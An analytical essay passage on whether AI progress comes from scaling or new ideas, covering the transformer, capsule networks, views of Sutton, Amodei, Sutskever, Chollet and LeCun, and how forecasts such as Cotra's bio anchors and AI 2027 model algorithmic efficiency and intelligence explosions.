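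Others replied that fully connected networks were the wrong comparison, because recurrent networks, the LSTM, attention and self-attention came between them and the transformer. The 2017 transformer paper itself combined several ideas. Another participant was wrong to object that language models had no scaling laws before the transformer. A December 2017 paper reported regular power laws for LSTMs without citing the transformer.

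The best example of gradual progress was a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible. Contestants made training 15 times as fast with 21 changes, which together affected nearly every part of the model and its software. Each change increased the speed by about 14% on average, compounded. A field can evidently make a lot of progress through small improvements. But the contest started from a transformer and rewards entrants for improving an existing program, so it is unlikely to produce a new kind of network.

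The two sides were partly talking about different things, since a design can change abruptly while performance improves smoothly. One participant guessed that new approaches usually start promising in theory and bad in practice, and that people adopt them only when they become slightly better than the old ones. The first cars were little better than horses. Neural translation is a closer example. It worked on quite different principles from the older statistical systems, but the 2014 version with attention still scored below one of them, Moses. Someone watching only the best score would have missed the change until neural systems took the lead.

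Whether the transformer was a breakthrough depends on which part of the gain one means. Multiple heads, scaled scores and position vectors were separate refinements that a translation system could have adopted one by one. Parallel training, however, required removing every recurrent layer. Even a single LSTM layer has to process the text token by token, so removing five layers out of six would still leave a sequential step for every token. Many small steps led up to the transformer, but removing the last recurrent layer was a real jump. It looked like one more improvement on small benchmarks because its main benefit was what it allowed people to do afterwards.

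### Capsule networks and hindsight

In late 2017, much of the excitement was about a different idea, capsules. Sabour, Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had published *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* in October, four months after the transformer paper. Image-recognition networks were then good at detecting features such as edges but poor at representing how the parts of an object fit together. The paper replaced single numbers inside the network with small vectors, called capsules, that could also describe a part's position and size.

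Each capsule predicts the properties of the larger objects it might belong to, so a nose capsule predicts where the face should be. The network then adjusts its connections for each image:

1. Each capsule starts by dividing its output equally among the capsules in the next layer.
2. Each capsule in the next layer adds up the predictions it receives, weighted by these shares.
3. Where a prediction agrees with the combined result, the network raises that connection's score. A softmax turns the scores into new shares, and the process repeats.

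With two possible objects, the shares start at 0.50 each. If the nose's prediction has an agreement of 1 with the face and 0 with the other object, the shares become 0.73 and 0.27. If the eyes and mouth predict the same face, the connections to it grow stronger together.

In early tests, capsule networks matched the best methods at recognising handwritten digits and halved the error rate at recognising toys seen from different angles. According to the investor newsletter Air Street Press, people called them "potentially revolutionary" and an "amazing breakthrough". The University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017) reports that Hinton, whose earlier work had transformed image recognition, told the New York Times he thought history was going to repeat itself.

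*Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that nobody had managed to make capsule networks work on datasets of reasonable size, despite major efforts. It also reports that the hierarchy of parts and wholes, the main idea behind the design, did not appear in the networks. Air Street Press adds that the routing took a lot of computation and that training was very sensitive to its initial settings. Larger datasets and better hardware also reduced many of the weaknesses that capsules were meant to fix.

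Air Street Press contrasts this with the transformer, which addressed a problem that more compute and data could not solve. The contrast is reasonable but much easier to draw now, because in 2017 nobody could be sure that ordinary image networks would improve so much with scale. In the first Hacker News discussion of the transformer paper, some readers expected it to be out of date within months, and one asked what it could do for capsule networks.

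Hinton proposed a better test at the time. In the University of Toronto's *How U of T's 'godfather' of deep learning is reimagining AI*, he warns that "until it works on large datasets, you shouldn't believe it". That test would have correctly separated the transformer, which had already succeeded on standard translation benchmarks, from capsule networks. But RLHF for language models and having models write out their working also gave poor results in 2017, so anyone who abandoned every idea that failed the test that year would have discarded both.

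Histories that include only successes hide this difficulty. Suppose five successful methods were all simple and general, and so were 45 methods that failed. Someone who studied only the successes would see both traits every time, but someone choosing among all 50 in advance would have had a one-in-ten chance of picking a success. The true number of failures is unknown because most never become well known enough to be counted. Barnett's catalogue and the table above both have this bias, so they make the advances look more predictable than they were.

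### Different kinds of change

The advances also changed different things. The transformer changed how efficiently a network learns, RLHF changed how a trained model behaves, and chain-of-thought changed how much computation goes into an answer. Reinforcement learning for reasoning gave laboratories another way to use training compute, and systems engineering increased the amount of compute they could use.

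These differences affect who pays. A laboratory pays for a better architecture or a round of RLHF during development, and users then benefit at little extra cost per answer. Written reasoning makes every answer more expensive, which can be worthwhile for a hard problem that comes up once but wasteful for a simple question that millions of people ask.

The advances also depend on one another to different degrees. Reinforcement learning for reasoning needed written reasoning steps and a capable base model, and building that model took parallel training and the systems to run it. This kind of reinforcement learning didn't need RLHF, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without human preference data.

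## Does the record support pure scaling or reliance on new ideas?

The pure-scaling view has two versions, and much of the dispute comes from confusing them. The strong version is that a model with the same architecture and training objective will keep getting more capable as laboratories make it larger. The weak version is that progress comes from simple, general methods that can use more and more compute, including methods that researchers find along the way. GPT-3 supports both versions. Reinforcement learning for reasoning counts against the strong version because it added a new objective.

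| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong scaling | Ability follows pretraining, so equally well pretrained models are about equally able | Large gains without better pretraining, or larger runs that bring no gain |
| Weak scaling | The methods that last are few and general, and they gain from more compute | Lasting gains from methods built on human knowledge of particular tasks |
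| New ideas | Progress slows as a method ages and recovers when someone invents another | Long periods of fast progress without a new method |

### What the scaling side argues

Defenders of scaling often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built human knowledge of the task into their systems, which helped at first but later limited them. Methods that relied on more computation then overtook those systems. In chess, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 won through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how masters think. Sutton argued that this pattern occurs because researchers plan as if their compute were fixed, although compute becomes far cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical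 project. He named search and learning as the two kinds of method that can use unlimited compute.

This is the weak claim, and Sutton doesn't think language models are a good example of it. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn by imitating what people have written, which is another way of building in human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

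Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay "The Scaling Hypothesis" comes closer to the strong claim. (Branwen uses "weak" for a different idea, that researchers must invent the parts of an artificial brain one by one.) Branwen argues that once researchers have a scalable architecture such as self-attention, they can train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict the data. A network first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar, and after that it can reduce its errors only by learning facts and how to reason.

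Sutskever has illustrated the same point with a detective novel whose last page names the culprit. Suppose there are ten suspects, and a better model gives the right name a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1. Its loss on that token falls by ln 9, or about 2.2. If only one token in 10,000 requires this kind of inference, the average loss falls by 0.00022. A tiny drop in loss can reflect a large gain in understanding. Loss is a blunt measure, though, because an equally small drop could come from slightly better guesses about punctuation.

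Dario Amodei has called his version the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis since 2017, when he described it in an internal document at OpenAI. In February 2026 he told Patel that he still held it. Clever techniques matter little, he said, and only about seven things matter a lot:

- the amount of raw compute;
- the quantity of data;
- the quality and breadth of the data;
- the length of training;
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal through reinforcement learning;
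- two items to do with normalization and conditioning, which keep the numbers stable as training grows.

The list covers most of the later advances. GPT-3 increased the compute, Chinchilla increased the data, and reasoning models added an objective. In a 2023 interview Amodei also included the structure of the network, citing the LSTM's trouble with distant text as an example of how structure can keep compute from having its effect. Chain-of-thought is the main omission, because nothing on the list concerns how much computation a model spends on each answer. The document is unpublished, and Amodei described it after most of these events, so the list is weaker evidence of foresight than a public prediction would be. The claim is also weak, despite the remark about clever techniques, because somebody has to find an objective or a structure that scales.

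Pachocki contrasts AI with ordinary software, where engineers design separate techniques for separate capabilities. In AI, he says, other methods are ways of harnessing a trained predictor. He also calls the predictor a compressor. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a token with predicted probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits. At the losses OpenAI published, a million tokens of its code would take up about 179 kilobytes with GPT-3.5 and 137 with the later model whose loss was 0.76.

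Pachocki keeps the training objective fixed but expects advances in how to train for it, possibly with AI's help. A better training algorithm would produce a better compressor at the same model size, so his account still leaves plenty of room for new methods.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

The best evidence against the strong claim comes from Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws. He replied to Pachocki that loss is an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives more figures from Kaplan's reply. o1 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o and o3, about 0.90, and scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, between GPT-4o's 127 and o3's 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6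 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, and they scored 130, 133 and 140.

With better pretraining, GPT-4.5 reached a loss of about 0.876 and a score of 137, ten points above GPT-4o and twelve below o3. If scores had kept rising at the same rate as loss fell, OpenAI would have needed a loss of about 0.84 to match o3 by pretraining alone. It had no base model that good until 2026, the year after o3's release. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from two models that also differed in their post-training, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that the scores came from different test set-ups. Still, reinforcement learning seems to have produced in months a gain that would have taken at least another year with larger pretraining runs.

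Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a lower bound on its capabilities but no upper bound. Ivanov illustrates the lack of an upper bound with an extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could otherwise be arbitrarily capable.

The strong claim also predicts that progress at OpenAI should have nearly stopped between 2023 and late 2025, when its base models hardly improved. But progress continued through post-training, as Don't Worry About the Vase points out. Open models also kept improving at a fixed loss, though Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading closed models.

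A defender of the strong claim can reply that the base model already had the ability and reinforcement learning only brought it out. The experiments on repeated sampling partly support this, at least for short math problems. But this reply makes the claim much less useful. If nobody can use an ability, or even easily detect it, without a second method, then scaling up the first method was not enough to produce the systems people now have. It is also hard to predict from loss which abilities will appear. When OpenAI published its curve, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

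Training compute gives a separate reason for doubt. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, another author of the 2020 scaling laws, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms but stressed that compute remains an important foundation. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put GPT-4.5 near 2 × 10^26, so most of the 2026 Claude models would have used less than half as much compute as GPT-4.5.

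The disclosure is less decisive than it looks. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so that compute has not been left out. But Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the thread, points out that "most" models need not include the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, which may well have used more. Nesov also suspects that Anthropic trained at least one smaller model partly on a larger model's output, in which case the smaller model benefited from compute that its own total doesn't include. He estimates that the newest improvements in pretraining have the same effect as about three times as much compute. That is a significant gain, but a laboratory could get the same effect from about a year of ordinary growth in compute.

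### What the new-ideas side argues

Sutskever, whose work at OpenAI helped establish scaling, gave the best-known statement of the opposing view in an interview with Patel in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that the field was returning to research, now with big computers. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main complaint was that models generalize much worse than people. He compared them to a student who masters every known technique in competitive programming through 10,000 hours of practice, and said that a student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

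A few days later he clarified that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. The rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 contradicts his 2024 remark that pretraining had plateaued, but not this 2025 position. If the fall came mostly from a backlog of research, it even fits his description of research with big computers. His claim that something is missing is harder to test, because loss on unseen code doesn't measure how quickly a model can pick up an unfamiliar skill.

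François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles, drew a similar lesson from o3, writing that "further progress is about new ideas." Each puzzle shows a few examples of a transformation on colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule. Scores on the first version rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. That December, o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute per puzzle. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to that level.

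Chollet's numbers support both sides. Scores rose by about 70 points with the change of method and by another 12 with a 172-fold increase in compute. OpenAI had also trained the model on most of the public practice puzzles, so part of the first gain may reflect preparation for the test. The new idea also turned out to be simpler than Chollet guessed. He suspected that o3 used a second model to guide a search through many possible lines of reasoning, as AlphaGo's successors did with moves. A month later, DeepSeek matched o1 by training a model with simple rewards for correct answers. It had also tried tree search and step-by-step grading, but reported both as unsuccessful.

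Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects language models more thoroughly. One of his arguments is mathematical. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)^n

With e at 0.1%, a 10,000-token answer would succeed about once in 22,000 tries. The formula assumes a model can never recover from a mistake, but reasoning models can. During R1-Zero's training, its answers became much longer and much more accurate at the same time. The argument therefore fails, at least as a general limit.

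LeCun's other argument is that text alone can't teach a machine how the physical world works. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, a company that builds "world models". These learn from video and other sensory data, and predict an abstract description of what will happen next instead of every pixel or token. The advances examined here provide little evidence for or against this argument, because researchers measured them almost entirely on text, code and mathematics. However, language models' groundbreaking mathematical results count against his broader claim that they cannot really reason.

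The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, about a year before GPT-4. He argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, and that reliable reasoning would require combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which manipulate explicit rules and variables. The title has proved a poor forecast, but the case for hybrids has held up better. In July 2025 Marcus argued that o3 and Grok 4 had vindicated it, because such models improve greatly when they can run code. The checker in reinforcement learning for reasoning is often a symbolic program too. But developers mostly gave a general network ordinary tools and trained it to use them, rather than designing symbolic reasoning into the network itself, as advocates of hybrids had usually proposed.

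Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes the most moderate position of the five. In interviews around the end of 2025, he said that his company divides its effort about equally between scaling and innovation. He thought that human-level AI might need one or two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer, perhaps in planning or in learning continually after training, but he did not rule out that scaling would be enough. Results in 2026 can hardly contradict his view, since it allows for both outcomes. The division of effort is more informative, because a company that believed the strong claim would have little reason to devote half its effort to innovation.

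### New methods as a way to continue scaling

Scott Alexander proposed a way to combine the two views in his May 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that new paradigms were useful in the past because they let scaling continue after an old one could no longer turn scale into results efficiently. Language models still seem to benefit from scale, so for now laboratories don't need a new paradigm and won't risk much on one. If that benefit ran out, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while laboratories tried proposals they already had, after which scaling would continue from where it had stopped.

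Reasoning models are his best case. In late 2024, many people thought pretraining was exhausted, and by the following spring several companies had a second way to use compute. The components had been available for years, as Alexander's account requires. OpenAI and Anthropic also sped up at different times, as nostalgebraist pointed out. This fits a new method better than cheaper chips, which would have helped both companies at once.

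The timing of the other cases fits less well. The LSTM was still improving when the transformer replaced it, and GPT-4.5 and the losses of 2026 show that pretraining still worked when o1 appeared. Laboratories adopted the new methods because they were better, without waiting for the old ones to fail. Alexander is therefore too cautious in one respect, since a new method can speed up progress before the old one stalls.

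His estimate of a few months has less support. Networks first wrote out their reasoning steps in 2017, but this became a standard technique only in 2022. About three years passed between the first published RLHF results for GPT-2 in 2019 and ChatGPT. Part of the delay came from waiting for larger models, which laboratories now have. But he also assumes that laboratories would notice the problem. They wasted compute for two years by following the mistaken 2020 advice on model size, and few people noticed because larger models kept performing better anyway.

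### Old ideas and the falling loss of 2026

Many of the ideas were already years old when they began to work, so anyone who attributes progress to new ideas has to explain the delay. One answer is that the discovery was finding out which old idea would work. This is reasonable, because nobody could have known in 2022 that checking only the final answer would produce long, self-correcting reasoning. But progress would then depend less on inventing methods than on testing known ones in larger models, which takes a lot of compute.

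The "steady supply" of new ideas is also doubtful. The record contains only a handful of changes as large as the transformer in nine years, with long periods of bigger runs and better data between them. The supply was steady if every 14% improvement to a training program counts, but Chollet and LeCun are not asking for more improvements of that kind.

The recent fall in pretraining loss also fits the view poorly. OpenAI's loss fell fastest about nine years after the transformer paper, with the same training objective, and the likeliest causes are larger runs and many accumulated improvements, neither of which is a new paradigm. The reported reuse of layers in OpenAI's Astra may be an exception, since it would be a real change to the architecture. Outsiders can't currently tell whether that change produced much of the fall. If it did, the 2026 fall would be evidence for reliance on new ideas.

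### What the weak claim rules out

The weak claim fits the cases best, but that may be because it rules out very little. Anyone can call a method simple and general after it has worked. The claim is useful only if we can use it to predict which methods are unlikely to work.

The scaling view does make testable predictions, and several have been right. It implies that checking a model's final answer should work better than having people grade every step, and DeepSeek's result was consistent with that. It would also have predicted the failure of capsule networks, which built in a theory of how objects divide into parts and which nobody managed to scale. Finally, it predicts that the most valuable methods will be those whose advantage grows with compute. This could easily have been wrong, but on the available measurements, the transformer and mixture-of-experts both gain with scale, and written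 reasoning helped only models above a certain size. The four later refinements to the transformer, whose advantage was nearly constant, were far less valuable.

RLHF fits the weak claim poorly. In the InstructGPT experiments, a small set of suitable examples beat a far larger set of unsuitable ones, so human knowledge of what makes a good answer mattered more than compute. Better training text raises the same problem when developers fill it with exam-style questions, because they are choosing in advance what the model should be good at. These are lasting gains from human knowledge, which the weak claim says should not happen. Its defenders can answer that models are now taking over the writing and grading of such data, so the human part will shrink, as it did in Go, but that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

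The claim also gives no way to predict which general method will succeed. Many simple methods that could have used more compute failed, and most of them are easy to overlook in hindsight. The remaining disagreement between the weak claim and a moderate new-ideas view, such as Hassabis's, is about where the next important method will come from. Continual learning, which Hassabis thinks may need a breakthrough, would be a good test. If a known, simple technique starts to work once models are large enough, that will repeat what happened with chain-of-thought. If success requires a design that nobody has thought of yet, researchers will have to invent it before more compute can help them test it.

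## How the classification changes forecasts

Forecasters have to estimate how much future models will gain from better methods, so they need some view of where such gains come from. Most of them work with effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency here means the compute-equivalent gain over the methods of a starting year, usually including gains from better data. A laboratory with ten times the compute of that year and methods three times as efficient has 30 times the effective compute. Forecasters can estimate future training compute partly from budgets and chip orders. For efficiency, they mostly extend the past trend, and their forecasts depend on what they think produced that trend.

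### Three ways to extend the same history

Suppose that over eight years training compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency rose 256-fold in total. Three simple models fit these invented figures:

1. *A smooth yearly rate.* Efficiency doubles every year whatever happens to compute, and 2^8 = 256.
2. *Rare jumps on a slow trend.* Efficiency grows 19% a year, which makes a factor of 4 over eight years, and two big advances each multiply it by 8. The total is 4 × 8 × 8 = 256.
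3. *A gain that grows with compute.* Efficiency rises as the square root of compute. Compute grew 65,536-fold, and the square root of that is 256.

The table shows how much effective compute would grow over the next four years.

| Growth in training compute | Smooth rate | Slow trend, no jump | Slow trend, one jump | Slow trend, two jumps | Gain tied to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 4,096 | 512 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 4,096 |
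| Twofold a year | 256 | 32 | 256 | 2,048 | 64 |
| None | 16 | 2 | 16 | 128 | 1 |

If jumps come at random and average one every four years, there is a 37% chance of none in this period, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of more. The second model therefore has about the same middle forecast as the first but a far wider range.

The smooth model and the compute-tied model give the same forecast while compute grows at its old pace, so we can't distinguish them using a history of steady growth. Their forecasts differ when growth slows. At the old pace, effective compute would rise 4,096-fold in four years. If compute only doubles each year, the same rise takes six years under the smooth model and eight under the compute-tied model. If compute stops growing, the rise takes 12 years under the smooth model and never happens under the compute-tied model.

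The record looks mixed. The two large changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified fit the compute-tied model, but the recent year of progress without much growth in training compute does not.

The compute-tied model also makes it easy to count a gain twice. A scaling curve fitted to recent transformers already includes their growing advantage over the LSTM, so a forecaster who extends that curve and then adds the advantage has included it in both factors.

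### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She used comparisons such as the human brain's computation to estimate how much compute the training would take, then projected when that much effective compute would be available. Her median estimate was around 2050.

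Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's section on efficiency, where she wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the forecast. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which a 2019 network needed 44 times less compute than a 2012 one to reach the same accuracy, a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress toward transformative AI, about 30% a year, because researchers can't optimize directly for a system nobody has built. She separately considered the chance of a "breakthrough" that would make an impossible training task feasible.

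Later data put efficiency growth at about 200% a year. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, considers this the main reason her date was too late. He compares her assumptions, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with figures from Epoch AI. Both forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. At constant rates, a trillion-fold increase, roughly the distance Alexander has in mind, would take 21.6 years at the expected pace and 11.7 at the measured one. Correcting only the efficiency rate gives 13.1 years, so that rate accounts for most of the error.

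Cotra's 30% may still have been a fair estimate of the pace of invention. It matches Steve Byrnes's figure for improvement in the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding Chinchilla. If much of the measured 200% came from enlarging models that already used the transformer, she was roughly right about that pace, but her forecast needed the total gain at the frontier, which she underestimated. In that case, her model would also be more sensitive to compute, because a slowdown in spending would delay her date both directly and by slowing efficiency gains.

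If the gains came from rare jumps, that would mainly change her range of dates. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that she had used single values for variables such as efficiency growth instead of distributions that change over time, which made her forecast overconfident. Her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

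Cotra has since moved her dates earlier. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons included surprisingly fast progress and a lower bar for what counts as transformative. According to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), her January 2026 forecasts for software engineering soon looked much too conservative as well.

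### Aschenbrenner's two counts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, counted two kinds of progress separately in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, written in 2024 before o1. The first was growth in effective compute for base models. He expected compute and efficiency each to grow about 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year. His best guess was that effective compute would rise 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, with efficiency contributing a factor of 100.

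The second count covers what Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", changes that let people use abilities a base model already has. It includes RLHF, chain-of-thought, tools and longer inputs. He thought the gains from RLHF and chain-of-thought were large, but left them out of the 100,000 because he found them hard to put on the same scale. Of the four famous advances, his efficiency trend could therefore include only the transformer.

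He explicitly assumed a smooth rate, writing that individual discoveries seem random but the long-run trend is a straight line on a graph. In a note, he put the gain from a transformer-like breakthrough at very roughly tenfold, or two years of his trend. Another such breakthrough would add to the progress he forecast, but his forecast doesn't depend on one. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 352-fold at 2023 budgets equals five years of that trend, which makes the transformer look much more important.

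If efficiency grows 30% a year between jumps, it rises 2.9-fold in four years instead of 100-fold. Effective compute then grows 2,900-fold without a jump and 29,000-fold with a tenfold jump, which is still less than his best guess.

His second count already consists of events, and he made a good guess about one of them. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their own errors, and o1 appeared within months. He also estimated that letting models use 10,000 times as many tokens on a problem might be worth a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute. But he took that ratio from a study of the board game Hex, and he did not include the gain in his total for effective compute.

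### AI 2027, the AI Futures Model and GATE

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superhuman. Gundlach and colleagues cite it and Epoch AI's economic model GATE as examples of forecasts that assume smooth efficiency gains at any level of compute.

The calculations behind *AI 2027* also assumed, without its creators noticing, that if AI assistance permanently doubled the speed of research, efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, as though improvements never became harder to find. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) corrected this. With one forecaster's median settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming AI had a smaller effect on research before that point, partly because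 of diminishing returns. Another year came from counting the compute that experiments use.

The newer model still treats compute and research as separate contributions. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that each tenfold rise in training compute adds a fixed number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that research currently adds a fixed number per year at any level of compute. If large gains depend on scale, research should add fewer points when compute stalls, and the forecast would be too early in those scenarios. Kokotajlo has wondered whether to represent new paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the trend's slope. That would put more probability on both very early and very late dates, even if the median stayed the same.

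AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his own median has moved again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. The later update estimates that progress has run at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. This is a good result for a detailed scenario, but it doesn't favor a smooth rate over rare jumps, because even if rare jumps do occur, most periods of little more than a year would contain none.

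GATE bases its compute requirement on the same kind of brain comparison as Cotra's report, and its median settings put human-level AI in 2034. It converts research effort into efficiency, with each gain harder than the last, and multiplies that efficiency by training compute. If growing compute produced part of the past efficiency gain, a model of this kind wrongly attributes that part to research effort and will overestimate what automated researchers could do without more compute. If the past gain came from a few lucky discoveries, the average return on research effort is a poor guide to the next few years.

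### Alexander's waiting-time rule

Anyone who expects a jump needs some way to date it. In his essay on Astral Codex Ten about new paradigms, Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If an advance is T years old, the chance of a comparable one within the next t years is

t/(T + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of another advance of this size is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, within three years and 50% within nine. For modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. He concludes that even people who think human-level AI needs another such advance should not assume it is far away.

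The formula assumes that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances. If the last advance was T years ago and the next is W years away, the fraction of the gap already past is T/(T + W), which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The next advance comes within t years if that fraction is at least T/(T + t). The probability of this is 1 − T/(T + t), or t/(T + t).

The three-year figure doesn't depend much on this exact assumption. If comparable advances came at a constant rate of one every nine years, the chance within three years would be 28%. The difference is larger over 27 years, where the chance is 75% by Alexander's rule and 95% at the constant rate.

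Counting years may be a mistake, though, because the field has grown so quickly. Suppose research effort doubles every three years and each unit of effort is equally likely to produce the advance. The next three years would then contain more effort than the past nine, so the same rule applied to effort gives 53%. Alexander similarly thinks AI's help could make the next wait shorter than the rule implies, since growth in the number of researchers usually cancels the increasing difficulty of discoveries. That seems reasonable, but nobody has measured whether the field is growing faster than big ideas are getting harder to find.

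The choice of advance matters even more. These are the results for the landmarks on Alexander's own list, using his dates:

| Latest advance that counts as comparable | Age in 2026 | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought and test-time compute, 2024 | 2 | 60% |
| RLHF and chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 43% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% |
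| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 5% |

Someone who considers reasoning models as important as the transformer should count the time since the last breakthrough from 2024, or from 2010 if they consider both to be engineering refinements of deep learning. The rule turns this judgement about the past into a probability, but it can't be used to make the judgement. The list may also omit the most recent breakthrough, since people can take years to recognize one.

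The rule also gives the chance of *some* comparable advance, which may not be the one required for human-level AI. A better method for learning from video, for example, might not help with continual learning. There would also be a delay between inventing a method and using it. Alexander thinks this delay would be short, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and laboratories now have the chips. If the delay were one year, the chance of having the new method in use within three years would be the chance of its invention within two, or 18%.

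### Research that speeds itself up

If AI systems did most AI research, each improvement might help produce the next one sooner. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion if it happens without much growth in compute. Whether it accelerates depends on the returns to research, usually written r. Each doubling of all the research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If effort grows in proportion to efficiency, then each doubling of efficiency takes

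2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last. If the first takes six months, ten take a little over three years. With r = 0.6, each takes 59% longer than the last, and ten take about 86 years.

Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, and Epoch AI argues that they need two corrections. They assume that efficiency grows about threefold a year, but Epoch's author now thinks the rate is nearer tenfold, which would raise r several times over. They also ignore the contribution of growing training compute to the measured gains, so they overstate what research alone achieved. The author calls this dependence on compute a bottleneck, and he now considers an explosion less likely than he did, though he doesn't rule it out. Automated researchers might find methods that work much better with the same compute, but he asks why people haven't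 already found them if they are easy to find.

Forethought, a research organisation, thinks scale-dependence could raise or lower the estimate. The argument for lowering it is that past progress would have been slower with fixed compute. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

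The argument for raising it is that each new level of compute may make new methods worthwhile. An explosion that began after training runs had grown to 10^32 FLOP might find many improvements that would be useless at 10^27, and the slow past progress of small models would be little help in estimating how many. This is a good reason for wider uncertainty, but limited compute could slow the search for these improvements. Suppose a laboratory's chips can complete four full-size runs a year, or 400 runs at a hundredth of the size. If a method's advantage shows only at full size, the laboratory can test only four such methods a year, however many automated researchers it has.

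Better methods also have no effect until someone trains a model with them. When the AI Futures Project added this step to its forecasting model in 2026, the predicted takeoff became somewhat slower.

Progress through data may depend less on scale. Epoch AI suggests that better reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and automatic checks that models train on, might be enough to drive an explosion without larger training runs. Filtering training text may not need scale either, since Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until using all the text worked best.

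Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes two data problems that could slow this route. Developers now improve data largely by collecting what skilled people already know. Once AI systems are better than the best people, they will have to create better examples themselves, which takes more thought and compute. New methods will also lack the millions of explanations and code samples that help today's models understand the transformer. Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. If every doubling takes 50% longer, ten doublings at r = 1.2 take a little under five years instead of three, but each is still quicker than the last.

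Forethought considers fixed training compute a more serious obstacle. It might halve the speed of algorithmic progress and therefore halve r, which would fall from 1.2 to 0.6 in the example above. Measurements so far are compatible with both the three-year explosion and the much slower 86-year scenario.

### Caps on training runs

Some proposals for slowing AI development would limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would cap them at 10^24 FLOP. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms because, according to the draft, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. The draft describes this restriction as potentially controversial.

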